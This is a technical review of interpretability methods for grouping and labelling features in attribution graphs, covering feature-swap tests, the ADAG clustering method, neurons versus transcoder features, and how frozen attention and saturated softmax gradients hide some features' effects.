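The intervention multiplies the contribution of the source entity's features by −2 and that of the target's features by 20, then adds the results to the residual stream in the later layers. A swap counts as a hit if the target answer appears in the text the model then generates. This scoring is fairly generous, since it accepts a single content word of the answer anywhere in the continuation, or a first token that forms part of the answer. One swap in the Paintings domain counted as a hit although the probability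 of "Claude" peaked at about 6% and the original answer, "Georges", remained the most likely.

Amplifying dozens of features by a factor of 20 will disturb any model, so the test needs controls. For every swap, Birardi and Paulo drew three random sets of features from outside the labelled concept groups, each with the same number of features per layer as the labelled set. They also ran an influence-matched control, which adds the most influential features in the graph, regardless of label, until their combined influence equals that of the labelled set. This tests whether the labels add anything beyond selecting influential features.

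| Domain | Pairs | All three fields, strength 20 | Best single choice of fields for the domain | Best fields and strength for each pair | Random, best of three with strength search | Influence-matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 2,450 | 31.4% | 43.6% | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Books | 90 | 6.7% | 66.7% | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Products | 132 | 23.5% | 34.1% | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
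| Paintings | 90 | 4.4% | 6.7% | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The published numbers have some problems. The influence-matched result for Paintings covers only 56 of the 90 pairs, and the labelled features' lead on those pairs (16.1% against 7.1%) could easily be chance. For Products, the paper's detailed comparison lists 132 pairs and gives the labelled features 50.0%, not 41.7%, but its hit counts match its percentages only if there were 90 pairs. The random results for US states can't all be right either. The paper gives a hit rate of 4.6% for individual random sets at the default strength and 0.7% for the best of three sets after a search over strengths, but the best of several attempts can't do worse than the average attempt under the same scoring. These problems leave the Paintings result with very little support, but they don't undermine the result for US states, where the labelled features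 are far ahead on any version of the figures.

### What the search does to the hit rates

The headline figures, such as 72.8%, describe the best outcome over many attempts on each pair. Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of fields: each alone, each pair, and all three. For pairs that missed at strength 20, they tried strengths from 0.1 to 20 and stopped at the first hit. If none hit, they tried six more strengths within the range where the model's output changed fastest.

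Most of the gain comes from choosing which fields to use. With all three fields at strength 20, 31.4% of the US swaps succeed. Choosing the best combination for each pair raises this to 69.8%, and searching over strengths adds only three more points. If the same fields are used for every pair, the best rate is 43.6%, with the state and capital features. The headline figure is therefore the share of swaps for which at least one setting works. A single intervention planned in advance from the labels would probably succeed less often, although Birardi and Paulo found that the best combination depends mainly on the target, so it may be partly predictable.

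More attempts would also help the random features, which were tested with only three random sets, while the labelled features were tested with seven combinations of fields. If hits rose in proportion with seven random sets, the US rate would still be under 2%, but the Products rate could be as high as 18%, which would considerably reduce the labelled features' lead.

Leaving out features for the input field nearly always raised the hit rate. In the Books domain, features for the book and the author together gave 66.7%, and adding features for the character, the input field, lowered it to 5.6%. Birardi and Paulo's explanation is that input features encode what the model reads, while intermediate and answer features encode what it should produce. The labels made this difference in functional role visible, which is probably the best argument for using them.

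The strengths that worked were mostly well below the default, clustering around 2.4 and 6.9. At strength 20, the output sometimes began with a stray piece of code. Trying strengths of 50, 100 and 200 on 80 near misses produced no new hits.

In the controls, random features made the original answer disappear in 74% to 88% of the swaps, and in three of the four domains they did so more often than the labelled features. Disruption alone can remove an answer, so only producing a particular new answer supports a label, because that requires features that carry the new answer.

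Some of the failures suggest that features were mislabelled. When Birardi and Paulo tried to turn Windows into Oculus with the company features alone, the model should have named Palmer Luckey, the founder of Oculus, but it favoured "Rift", the company's headset. The features labelled with the company's name apparently represented the headset. In another case, a swap to Kansas produced Hutchinson, which is in Kansas but is not its capital.

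### The comparison with human labels

Only the Dallas graph has a public human annotation, so Birardi and Paulo compared their groups with human ones on that graph alone. They fixed Dallas as the target, used each of the other 49 states as the source, and varied only the features they amplified. The automatic groups changed 40 of the 49 answers to Austin, and the human groups changed 38. This difference is far too small to justify preferring one method, and the source features came from the automatic method in both cases.

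Swaps using the human-made groups amplified four features at a time on average, compared with about 97 for the automatic groups, and the typical strength that worked was half as large. Most of the features that the automatic method adds to a supernode may not be needed for the swap.

The paper's main text reports a score of 0 of 49 for the random control. According to the appendix, the condition with that score used the human annotators' own features with the labels shuffled. This is a more informative control than random features would have been. It used the same seven combinations of fields and the same search over strengths as the real labels, so the number of attempts alone cannot explain the hits. However, it amplified only three or four features at a time, and the larger automatic groups have no equivalent control.

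Taking the most influential features in the Dallas graph, without labels, worked for at most 6 of the 49 states. An earlier version of this control took the top 21, 100 or 200 features by influence but then used the automatic labels to sort them into fields, and it worked for 63%, 69% and 82% of the states. Without the labels, the same sets of features worked for 6%, 12% and 2%. So the influential features could do the job about as well as the full automatic groups, provided the researchers had some way to know which ones to leave out.

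### Frozen graphs and free attention

The groups come from graphs with frozen attention, but the swaps that tested them let attention change. Birardi and Paulo regard their hits as stronger evidence because of this, since freezing attention would force some of the effects. They also suspect that this difference explains some of the misses. If amplifying the Minnesota features changes where a later head attends, the model can depart from the path in the graph, which leaves out changes in attention.

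They did not test this by rerunning the failed swaps with attention frozen, so no one knows how many of the misses it explains. For future work, they suggest swapping attention head outputs along with the features.

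## Grouping MLP features by their causes and effects

Grouping features by the text they respond to relies on the example texts in which a feature is most active and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. Arora and colleagues argue that both kinds of evidence have a "locality bias", because they describe a feature only at the token where it is active. The words that activated the feature may come much earlier in the text, and its main effect may come much later. ADAG ("automatically describing attribution graphs") therefore groups features by what activates them and how they affect the model's output across a set of related prompts. Birardi and Paulo's probe prompting also uses several related prompts, but sorts features by their activations alone.

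### How far causes and effects reach

Arora and colleagues measured these distances in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using neurons as the features. For causes, they sampled 128 neurons from each layer and searched 1,000 web documents, each cut to 128 tokens, for the 20 on which each neuron was most active. They calculated how much each earlier token contributed to the neuron's activation. The eight preceding tokens explained the activation well only in the first three layers.

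To measure the effects of neurons, one paper took 100 documents and looked for the neuron in each layer that contributed most to the logit of the correct next token. In the first layer, this neuron was at an earlier position than the prediction more than half the time. Effects became more local in later layers, presumably because fewer attention layers remain to carry them to other positions.

The measurements leave out the marker at the start of every text. In later layers, most of a neuron's activation traces back to that marker, perhaps because attention heads often attend to it when there is nothing useful to copy, so the figures for those layers describe the smaller part of each neuron's input. They are still a fair argument against relying on example texts alone. The usual displays include the preceding words but don't show which ones mattered.

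### Attribution profiles

ADAG first traces a circuit for each prompt. As in the attribution graphs described earlier, it holds attention weights and normalisation factors at the values they had on the prompt. It also blocks gradients through the heads' queries and keys, a choice the next section examines. In Llama's MLPs, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers that both depend on the residual stream. ADAG gives each number half the credit so that the contributions still add up to the total.

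A neuron's attribution score is its activation multiplied by the gradient of the model's five highest logits, added together. ADAG keeps the neurons whose score is above 0.5% of that sum. It then computes two vectors for each one, which together make up the neuron's attribution profile on that prompt:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(f, x) = \left( x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i} \right)_{i=1}^{n} \qquad \mathrm{Contrib}(f, x) = \left( f(x)\, \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial f} \right)_{j=1}^{m}$$

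Here $f(x)$ is the feature's activation on prompt *x*, $x_i$ is the embedding of the *i*-th token, and $y_j$ is the logit of the *j*-th candidate for the next token. The input attribution, Attr, has one number per prompt token for how much that token contributed to the feature's activation. The output contribution, Contrib, has one number per candidate for how much the feature raised or lowered that candidate's logit. The default settings use only five candidates.

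In an invented example, a neuron has an activation of 2.0 on the Dallas prompt, of which 1.5 comes from "Dallas", 0.4 from "state" and 0.1 from the other words. It adds 0.6 to the logit of "Austin" and 0.3 to that of "Texas", and subtracts 0.1 from that of "Oklahoma". The profile includes any effects that pass through other neurons, whereas an edge in the graph covers only the direct influence of one neuron on another.

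### From profiles to groups

To compare two features on one prompt, ADAG takes the cosine similarity of their input attributions and, separately, of their output contributions. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. ADAG sets negative values to zero and combines the two similarities with a harmonic mean, which is low whenever either of them is low. It then averages the result over the prompts:

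$$S_{ij} = \frac{1}{|C_{ij}|} \sum_{c \in C_{ij}} \frac{2\, a_c\, b_c}{a_c + b_c}$$

where $a_c$ and $b_c$ are the input and output similarities of features *i* and *j* on prompt *c*, after the negative values have become zero, and $C_{ij}$ is the set of prompts whose circuits contain both features. If no circuit contains both, their similarity is zero.

Suppose two neurons both respond to "Dallas" and "state", with an input similarity of 0.9, but one mostly promotes "Texas" and the other "Austin", so their output similarity is only 0.1. The harmonic mean of the two similarities is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5, which might be enough to put the neurons in the same group. If one neuron promoted exactly what the other suppressed, their output similarity would be −1, ADAG would set it to zero, and the combined score would be 0 however well the inputs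 matched. If the pair that scored 0.18 also appeared together on a second prompt and scored 0.8 there, their final similarity would be the average, (0.18 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.49.

The formula counts a prompt only if both features appear in its circuit. If two neurons appear together on only one prompt out of 50, their similarity comes from that prompt alone, even if one of them is active on all the others. A neuron that helps to output any capital can therefore look very similar to one that matters only for Texas.

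The last step is spectral clustering, which treats the features as a network with links of strength $S_{ij}$ and looks for parts that are strongly linked inside and weakly linked to the rest. ADAG adds up each feature's links on the diagonal of a matrix *D* and computes the normalised Laplacian,

$$L = I - D^{-1/2}\, S\, D^{-1/2}$$

The eigenvectors of *L* with the *k* smallest eigenvalues give each feature *k* coordinates. ADAG then runs k-means on these coordinates. This algorithm repeatedly assigns each point to the nearest of *k* centres and moves the centres, until the assignments stop changing.

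Arora and colleagues chose *k* by hand, using 64 groups for questions about state capitals and 256 for addition. Their method provides no way to tell whether either number is right. ADAG also assigns every feature to exactly one group, even if the feature has no clear role. The language model that Patel and colleagues used could leave a feature ungrouped.

### How well the clusters hold together

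There was no accepted standard for a good group, so Arora and colleagues chose three measures:

- Size imbalance is the standard deviation of the group sizes divided by their mean. It is high when one huge group swallows most of the features.
- The silhouette score compares how close features are to their own group and to the nearest other group. It runs from −1 to 1, and a score near 0 means the groups overlap.
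- The share of opposing pairs counts pairs of features within a group whose effects have opposite signs on every candidate token.

They compared ADAG with variants of itself and with standard clustering methods. For the standard methods, they joined the two halves of each profile into one vector. Each cell gives the result for 16 groups, then for 64.

| Method | Size imbalance | Silhouette | Opposing pairs |
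|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG (harmonic mean, normalised Laplacian) | 0.34 / 0.39 | 0.07 / 0.19 | 0.1% / 0.0% |
| Ordinary mean, negatives set to zero, normalised | 0.25 / 0.40 | −0.10 / 0.14 | 1.3% / 0.5% |
| Harmonic mean, unnormalised | 1.91 / 3.05 | 0.09 / 0.20 | 1.3% / 11.7% |
| Ordinary mean, negatives set to zero, unnormalised | 1.79 / 2.04 | 0.09 / 0.27 | 0.5% / 5.2% |
| k-means | 2.97 / 4.16 | −0.06 / 0.02 | 14.4% / 10.3% |
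| Ward (merges similar groups step by step) | 3.28 / 5.18 | −0.08 / −0.05 | 14.6% / 12.4% |
| Spectral clustering on the joined vectors | 3.81 / 7.12 | −0.17 / −0.18 | 20.2% / 22.5% |

The standard methods do badly. Spectral clustering on the joined vectors has a size imbalance of 7.12, close to the maximum of about 8 for 64 groups, at which one group would hold practically everything. ADAG produces groups of similar size and almost never puts opposing features together. The harmonic mean should help keep opposing features apart because it gives those pairs a similarity of zero, but normalisation matters at least as much, since the unnormalised version uses the same harmonic mean and still gets 11.7% on that measure.

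The silhouette scores are low for every method. ADAG's 0.19 means that features are only slightly closer to their own group than to the nearest other group, so many of those near a boundary could reasonably be assigned to another group. The best score, 0.27, comes from a variant with much more uneven groups. ADAG's score is higher with 64 groups than with 16 and might rise further with more, but Arora and colleagues report only these two sizes. The profiles seem to vary fairly continuously, without sharp breaks that would determine the number of roles.

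### Describing the groups

ADAG averages the profiles within each group and has language models write two descriptions, one of the inputs that activate the group and one of its effects on the output. A fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model writes the input description from the prompts, with the most important tokens highlighted. Claude Haiku 4.5 writes the output description from the candidate tokens and the group's effect on each. To score a description, a simulator model predicts the numbers from the description alone, and ADAG measures the correlation between the predictions and the true values. ADAG keeps the best-scoring description of each kind, and a larger model condenses the pair into a short label.

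To compare these descriptions with human ones, Arora and colleagues used eight groups of neurons that people had sorted by hand for the Dallas question. An expert annotator received the same information as the models.

| Hand-made group | Inputs, human | Inputs, model | Outputs, human | Outputs, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Texas | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
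| capital | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| location | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| state | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| say Austin | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| say a capital | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| say a location | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Mean | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The models match the annotator on inputs and do considerably better on outputs. But each model score comes from the best of 20 attempts, selected by the same correlation that the table reports. Arora and colleagues found that going from 5 attempts to 20 raised the input scores substantially, so the annotator would probably compare better if each side had one attempt. Language models also did the scoring, and they may work better from descriptions written by other language models.

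The scores also support using two descriptions, one of what activates a group and one of what it promotes. The model's input descriptions average 0.57 for the three "say" groups and 0.90 for the other five. A "say Austin" group is defined by the word it promotes, and a description of what activates it misses most of that.

### ADAG on the capitals questions

Arora and colleagues then ran the whole pipeline, including the grouping, on 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. They set the neurons to zero one group at a time and recorded the new predictions.

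Zeroing a group labelled "capital city first token" changed the top answer to "Texas", at 93.4%. The model apparently still identified the state but no longer produced its capital. Zeroing "Dallas Texas" lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Zeroing "not[southern capitals]", a group whose label describes suppression, raised "Austin" to 98.4%. Zeroing most of the other groups had very little effect, which is only a rough control because the groups differ in size and influence.

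On the question about Georgia, the model tended to answer "Georgia" (about 63%) instead of "Atlanta" (about 34%) when an irrelevant group was zeroed. Zeroing the group labelled "state name bias" raised "Atlanta" to 43.6% and lowered "Georgia" to 34.0%, so the model answered correctly. This supports the label quite well, because removing a bias towards state names should help only on questions where the model was about to name the state.

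The labels are less stable than these results suggest. Arora and colleagues print two sets of labels for the 64 groups that differ in places. Group 36 is labeled "Los Angeles California" in one and "state tokens" in the other, and group 8 is labeled "not[factual city answers]" in one and "not[Phoenix Arizona]" in the other. Seventeen of the 64 labels in the full list begin with "not", and several of these, such as "not[direct answers]" and "not[factual answers]", are hard to tell apart.

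ADAG's "Dallas Texas" group also combines the city and the state, which the hand-made circuit keeps separate, and so hides the step from one to the other. ADAG is likely to group them because its profiles trace each neuron's activation all the way back to the prompt and its effects all the way forward to the answer. The word "Dallas" activates both Dallas neurons and Texas neurons, and both help to produce "Austin". Adding a question about Houston, which should activate Texas neurons but not Dallas ones, would not lower their similarity, because the formula ignores prompts where only one of the two appears.

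The results for Qwen3 32B, a larger open model from Alibaba, fit this explanation. Arora and colleagues found a cleaner circuit in it, but one of the main groups, labelled "Austin Dallas capital", covers the whole chain from city to answer. Zeroing this group lowered "Austin" from nearly 100% to 2.6%, so the group matters, but the grouping alone can't show that the model used Texas as an intermediate step. Profiles based on a neuron's direct neighbours in the graph might separate the steps.

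### ADAG on addition

ADAG does better than text-based grouping on arithmetic. The language-model pipeline of Patel and colleagues produced almost no labels that named an arithmetic mechanism. Arora and colleagues used ADAG to trace 10,000 addition prompts in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and plotted how strongly each group of features contributed for every pair of numbers. Among the groups active on 18 + 24, one contributes mainly when the sum is near 40 or 140, and another when the sum is even. Earlier work had found the same rules of thumb in this model. ADAG probably did better because it was run on so many sums.

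The evidence that these groups produce the answer is weaker. Neither zeroing nor doubling any single group changed the model's top answer for 18 + 24. Zeroing the group for even sums shifted a little probability to the odd numbers 41 (2.8%) and 43 (1.5%), as expected from its label. If many rules of thumb contribute to the answer, removing one shouldn't change it, but testing this would require removing several at once.

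Arora and colleagues also applied ADAG to prompts that lead the model to give harmful medical advice, and found groups that, when steered, made such advice more or less common.

### Neurons as the unit

ADAG can group any kind of feature, but all of these experiments use neurons. Neurons tend to be polysemantic, so this choice needs some justification. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides it through a test on subject-verb agreement. For example, the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents".

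One study ranked the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B by attribution score on 300 pairs of sentences, then replaced the activations of all but the top neurons with averages. On 40 new pairs, it measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. It also ablated only the top neurons to check that the preference disappeared. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests. Circuits made of SAE features needed about the same number of units.

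Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they treated the entries of the MLP's output vector as neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations inside the MLP, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The nonlinear function acts on each of these activations separately, which makes it natural to treat them as units. A better attribution method, which ADAG later adopted, closed the remaining gap with SAEs.

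Subject-verb agreement is a narrow test, with four sentence patterns and one grammatical distinction. A small circuit can also still be hard to read. When Arora and colleagues pruned the connections between neurons as well, they still needed about 100,000 edges to preserve 80% of the effect. On the Dallas question, they traced 257 neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which they sorted by hand into six groups. Steering five of the six groups changed the top prediction. They named automatic clustering as the main thing missing.

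Patel and colleagues' pipeline grouped 32 neurons per graph, compared with 27 transcoder features. The neurons were a much smaller share of their graphs, which had 148 nodes on average, compared with 45 for the transcoder graphs. That smaller share partly reflects how many neurons the researchers kept.

The main advantage of grouping neurons is that they are the model's own parts, so there is no reconstruction error. This means there are no error nodes between a group and the answer unless neurons are pruned. The main disadvantage is that ADAG assigns each neuron to a single group across all prompts, so a neuron that does different jobs on different prompts still gets only one role.

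### Transcoder features that match neurons

The choice between neurons and transcoder features may matter less than it seems. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares the features of 13 open transcoders with the neurons of the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models they imitate. It calls a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if the directions it responds to and writes both match those of a single neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 depending on the transcoder.

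They treat each neuron as two units, one for positive activations and one for negative. A neuron's activation in these models is approximately the product of two numbers, so it can have either sign. The two signs respond to different input directions and have opposite effects on the output, so a grouping should be able to put them in different groups. Arora and colleagues' hand-made groups already list a sign for each neuron.

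Neuron features make up a small share of most dictionaries but a large share of feature activations. In late layers of the Gemma 3 models, they account for 58% of activations in the smallest model and 83% in the largest. In attribution graphs, they also make up at least 40% of the nodes in the last third of layers for every transcoder except one, which had about 38%. In early layers, their share was never above 33%. Someone who groups transcoder features from late layers is therefore often grouping neurons without knowing it.

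Shabalin and Piotrowski also asked whether the remaining features correspond to anything in the model. They trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting weights. Of about 32,000 features, 9,800 had a close match in the other run, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. Transcoders with a million features, about 30 times as many, had only about twice as many matches (22,000).

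Shabalin and Piotrowski then compared how the transcoder and the real MLP respond to small changes in their input. The similarity was only about 0.3 with all features, about the same with the neuron features alone, and 0.05 with all the other features together. This measures local behaviour, and they acknowledge that they did not check it by intervention. Their arithmetic case is a partial exception, because ablating the contributions of a set of neuron features in Llama 3.1 8B lowered addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

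After someone retrains the transcoder, a group that consists mostly of other features may therefore no longer exist, or it may survive with different members if the new dictionary divides the same concept differently. Shabalin and Piotrowski did not study features that recur only approximately, so it remains unclear which of these happens. Repeating a grouping on a second dictionary would directly test whether its roles belong to the model.

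Transcoders still have some advantages over neurons. In a test with 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature for a phrase was active on that phrase 76% of the time, while the best neuron almost never was. Gemma 3 4B represented the colour red with three polysemantic neurons, and transcoder features combined two to four neurons into a clean "red" feature. A researcher working with neurons would have to find that combination by grouping them.

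Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features on the texts where they were most active, but noticeably harder over their full range of activations. A transcoder feature is active only about a third as often as the neuron it matches, so it seems to pick out the neuron's clearer cases. A label based on the texts that activate a neuron most may therefore be wrong on a prompt that activates it only weakly. ADAG partly avoids this because it calculates each profile on the prompts the researchers want to explain.

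### Cross-layer transcoders

The design of the dictionary also affects which features are available to group. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of cross-layer transcoder on Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer model. The designs differ mainly in how they select active features. JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold, while the TopK designs keep a fixed number of the strongest features. Per-Layer TopK keeps ten in every layer. Cross-Layer TopK keeps 360 in total for each token, and these can be in any layer. Cross-Layer BatchTopK sets one budget for a whole batch of tokens during training and uses thresholds afterwards.

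| Design | Active features per token | Reconstruction error | Unused features | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 41.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.6% | 3.0% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.0% | not reported | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 3.2% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Zhuo and colleagues averaged the two graph scores over 100 prompts. Cross-Layer TopK is best on both by a modest margin, but in every design around 40% of the influence from prompt to answer still passes through error nodes, so no grouping can assign a role to that part. JumpReLU has the second-best replacement score despite the worst reconstruction. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this ranking to its larger number of active features. The replacement score is therefore a poor guide to a dictionary's quality unless the dictionaries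 being compared have similar numbers of active features.

The choice of dictionary changes the location of the features more than it changes the scores. Cross-Layer TopK uses 12 to 14 features per token in most of the layers from 10 to 22, where reconstruction is hardest, but fewer than one in the last layer. Per-Layer TopK uses ten in each of these layers. A "say Austin" group could therefore have many late-layer features with one dictionary and hardly any with the other, for the same model. Differences in a group's size or depth are hard to interpret unless both graphs come from the same dictionary.

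Cross-layer transcoders can also skip steps that the model actually takes, as may have happened in the Copenhagen example. Shabalin and Piotrowski found some preliminary evidence of this in two small models, where the features that relied most on writing to later layers tended to be the least similar to any neuron. An attribution profile would not reveal a skipped step, because it records the tokens that activate a feature and the logits the feature changes, but not the steps between them.

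## What a grouping misses when attention is held fixed

Every grouping method described so far starts from a graph that treats attention weights as constants. Ameisen and colleagues describe this as splitting the problem into working out what the model does given its attention patterns, and then working out why it has those patterns. An attribution graph covers only the first part.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, point out that when attention is held fixed, the graph does not show why a head attended to one position and not another, or which heads carried the influence along an edge. The first omission is more serious for assigning roles, because it can leave a feature out of the analysis altogether.

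### Features that only direct attention

Suppose one head produces the answer at the last position. It gives position *j* an attention weight of $A_j$, and that position writes $v_j$ to the answer, so the answer is $y = \sum_j A_j v_j$. If a feature's activation *a* changes slightly, the product rule gives

$$\frac{dy}{da} = \sum_j A_j \frac{dv_j}{da} + \sum_j v_j \frac{dA_j}{da}$$

The first sum is the feature's effect, through the OV circuit, on what the head carries. The second is its effect, through the queries and keys, on where the head attends. Freezing attention sets every $dA_j/da$ to zero, so the second sum vanishes.

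Holding attention fixed can hide a feature's entire effect, as an invented example shows. A query attends to two positions with attention scores of 2 and 0, so the softmax gives the first position a weight of $e^2/(e^2+1) = 0.881$. The first position writes 1 to the answer and the second writes 0, so the answer is 0.881. A single feature on the key side supplies the whole score of 2 and does nothing else. Removing that feature leaves the answer unchanged if attention is frozen. If attention is recomputed, both scores become 0, the first position's weight falls to 0.5, and the answer falls by 0.381.

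The frozen graph therefore assigns no influence to a feature that accounts for over 40% of the answer. It also assigns none to any earlier feature that only activates this one, because the earlier feature's only path to the answer runs through it. The graph can miss a whole chain of features that determines where to attend.

Clustering cannot recover features that affect the output only by changing attention patterns, because they are removed before it starts. ADAG discards neurons with low attribution scores, and these neurons score zero. If they were kept, their output contributions would all be zero, so two neurons with very different effects on attention would look the same. Methods that group features by text miss them too, because they take their features from a pruned graph, and pruning removes features with no influence in the graph. These methods could in principle describe such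 a feature if it were kept, since its example texts don't depend on the graph.

Few features are likely to act only on attention. More often, a feature probably acts partly through attention and partly through the information the heads move. Such a feature stays in the graph, but its influence is mismeasured and its role is based on only part of what it does. Ameisen and colleagues suspect something similar in their acronym example, where "National" has very little influence on the answer "DAG", perhaps because its main effect is on attention.

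The S-Inhibition heads in the indirect-object circuit are named for their effect on where the Name Mover heads attend. A graph with frozen attention would miss that effect, and it could miss other roles that work by changing attention.

The input half of an ADAG profile has the same gap. If the words "state containing" affect a feature only by making a head attend to "Dallas" and copy information from it to the feature, the feature's profile will include "Dallas" but omit "state containing".

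### Why ADAG blocks queries and keys

In ADAG, Arora and colleagues use an attribution method called RelP, which blocks gradients through the queries and keys. The benefit is that, at any layer, multiplying each entry of the residual stream by its gradient and adding the results over all positions gives exactly the logit.

If the queries and keys were credited as well, the contributions would no longer add up to the answer. In the invented example, removing what the first position writes lowers the answer by 0.881, and removing the key feature lowers it by 0.381. Those effects total 1.262, more than the answer itself, which is 0.881. Both effects are real, but they overlap because a head's output depends jointly on where it attends and the information it reads there. A method that credits both needs a rule for dividing the overlap.

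Queries and keys overlap in the same way. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) give an example in which an input of 3 is multiplied by 4 to make the query and by 5 to make the key. The attention score is 12 × 15 = 180, but multiplying the input by its gradient gives 360, because this counts the input once through the query and again through the key. They halve the gradient to correct for this, but say that halving is too crude when a component contributes unequally to the query and the key.

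Arora and colleagues leave neuron attributions through the QK circuit to future work. They note that their clustering could use additional vectors for each feature. With a vector for effects on attention, the clustering could separate features that make heads attend to different positions, if the tracing step kept those features.

*DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in the image-generating model FLUX.1, also treats attention weights as constants and gives tractability as the reason.

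### Which head carried an edge

An edge adds up the influence over every path between two features, and the number of paths grows quickly. With 8 heads per layer and the option to bypass them, each attention layer offers nine routes. With 5 attention layers between the features, the number of paths is

$$(8+1)^5 = 59{,}049$$

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads. In each layer, a path from input to output can go through one head or skip them all, so there are $13^{12}$ paths, or about 23 trillion. Only one of them avoids every head. This is an undercount, because a path through several heads can pass through different token positions between them.

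A single backward pass computes the sum without listing the paths, so the edge takes little compute to calculate but is hard to break down. One could find a head's share by deleting its output in the frozen model and recomputing the edge. But these shares would overlap, because a path through two heads counts towards both, and they would not show the order in which the heads acted. Kamath and colleagues point out that cross-layer transcoders don't solve the problem either.

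Two edges in the graph can look alike but depend on heads with different roles. For example, one head might copy names while another copies whatever followed a repeated word. Either could carry "Mary" to the end of a sentence, and the graph would show a "Mary" feature promoting "Mary" in both cases, so grouping the features at each end of the edge can't separate the two mechanisms.

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, say that dozens of attention components can affect one edge. To address this, they change the model by adding a gate for every pair of positions in every head, then fine-tune it to close as many gates as possible while keeping its prediction loss near the original. In GPT-2, only 0.22% of the connections stayed open, with a target loss of 3.50 against 3.48 for the original model. In OLMo-7B, a larger open model,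 0.44% stayed open, with a target of 2.29 against 2.25. Circuits that accounted for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer needed up to four times fewer heads.

With fewer connections, it is much easier to tell which heads carry an edge. But the result describes the fine-tuned model, and a small change in loss does not show that the original model routes information the same way. Draye and colleagues also trained their GPT-2 on sequences of only 64 tokens, so the result gives little evidence about longer texts.

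### Why ordinary gradients are not enough

It might seem that one could solve the first problem by letting gradients pass through the softmax. Research on gradient attribution had already found a difficulty with this before attribution graphs became common. In the invented example, the gradient of the answer with respect to the first score is 0.881 × 0.119 = 0.105. Multiplying it by the score of 2 gives an estimated effect of 0.210, a little over half the true effect of 0.381. The estimate gets much worse as the score rises:

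| Score supplied by the key feature | Attention to the first position | True drop if the feature is removed | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.381 | 0.210 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.493 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.500 | 0.0005 |

At a score of 10, the softmax is saturated. Nearly all the attention is already on one position, so a small change in the score makes almost no difference. The gradient measures only the effect of small changes, so a feature gets less credit the more firmly it directs attention.

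Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found this problem in real models. They wanted a faster alternative to activation patching, which replaces one component's activation with its value on a different prompt and runs the model again. Doing this for every component of a large model is impractical, since a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B involves about 2.7 billion neuron activations. Attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. When Kramár and colleagues compared how the two methods ranked components in Pythia-12B, an open language model, attribution patching missed many important ones, especially queries and keys. Patching many of these had a large effect on attention, which suggests that saturation was the cause.

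Their correction recomputes the softmax with the replaced query or key to get the actual change in attention weights, and uses gradients only for the steps after that. In the invented example this gives the exact answer, because the output is linear in the attention weights. The correction greatly reduced the number of misses, and applying it to all the queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes. But it applies only to the query and key vectors themselves, so for a feature several layers earlier, the estimate still relies on ordinary gradients through every softmax in between.

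Edin and colleagues later found that gradients can vanish even when the softmax is not saturated. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two positions that both write 1, and ignores a third that writes 0. Blocking either of the first two moves its attention to the other, and the answer stays at 1. Only blocking both lowers it to 0. The gradient of the output *z* with respect to a score $s_j$ shows why:

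$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial s_j} = A_j \sum_{k \ne j} A_k\,(g_j - g_k)$$

where $g_j$ is how much the output would change per unit of attention to position *j*. If all the positions that receive much attention contribute the same thing, the differences are zero and so is the gradient. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. They found cases in every input they tested, with averages from 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset.

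GIM recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature during the backward pass. This spreads attention over more positions, which are less likely to contribute the same thing, so the gradient does not vanish. GIM also freezes the normalisation factors and halves gradients where two quantities are multiplied. On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests how well methods find the components responsible for a behaviour, GIM averaged 2.13 on one of the two measures, compared with 1.56 for the best earlier method with a full set of results. On the other measure, the two methods scored about the same.

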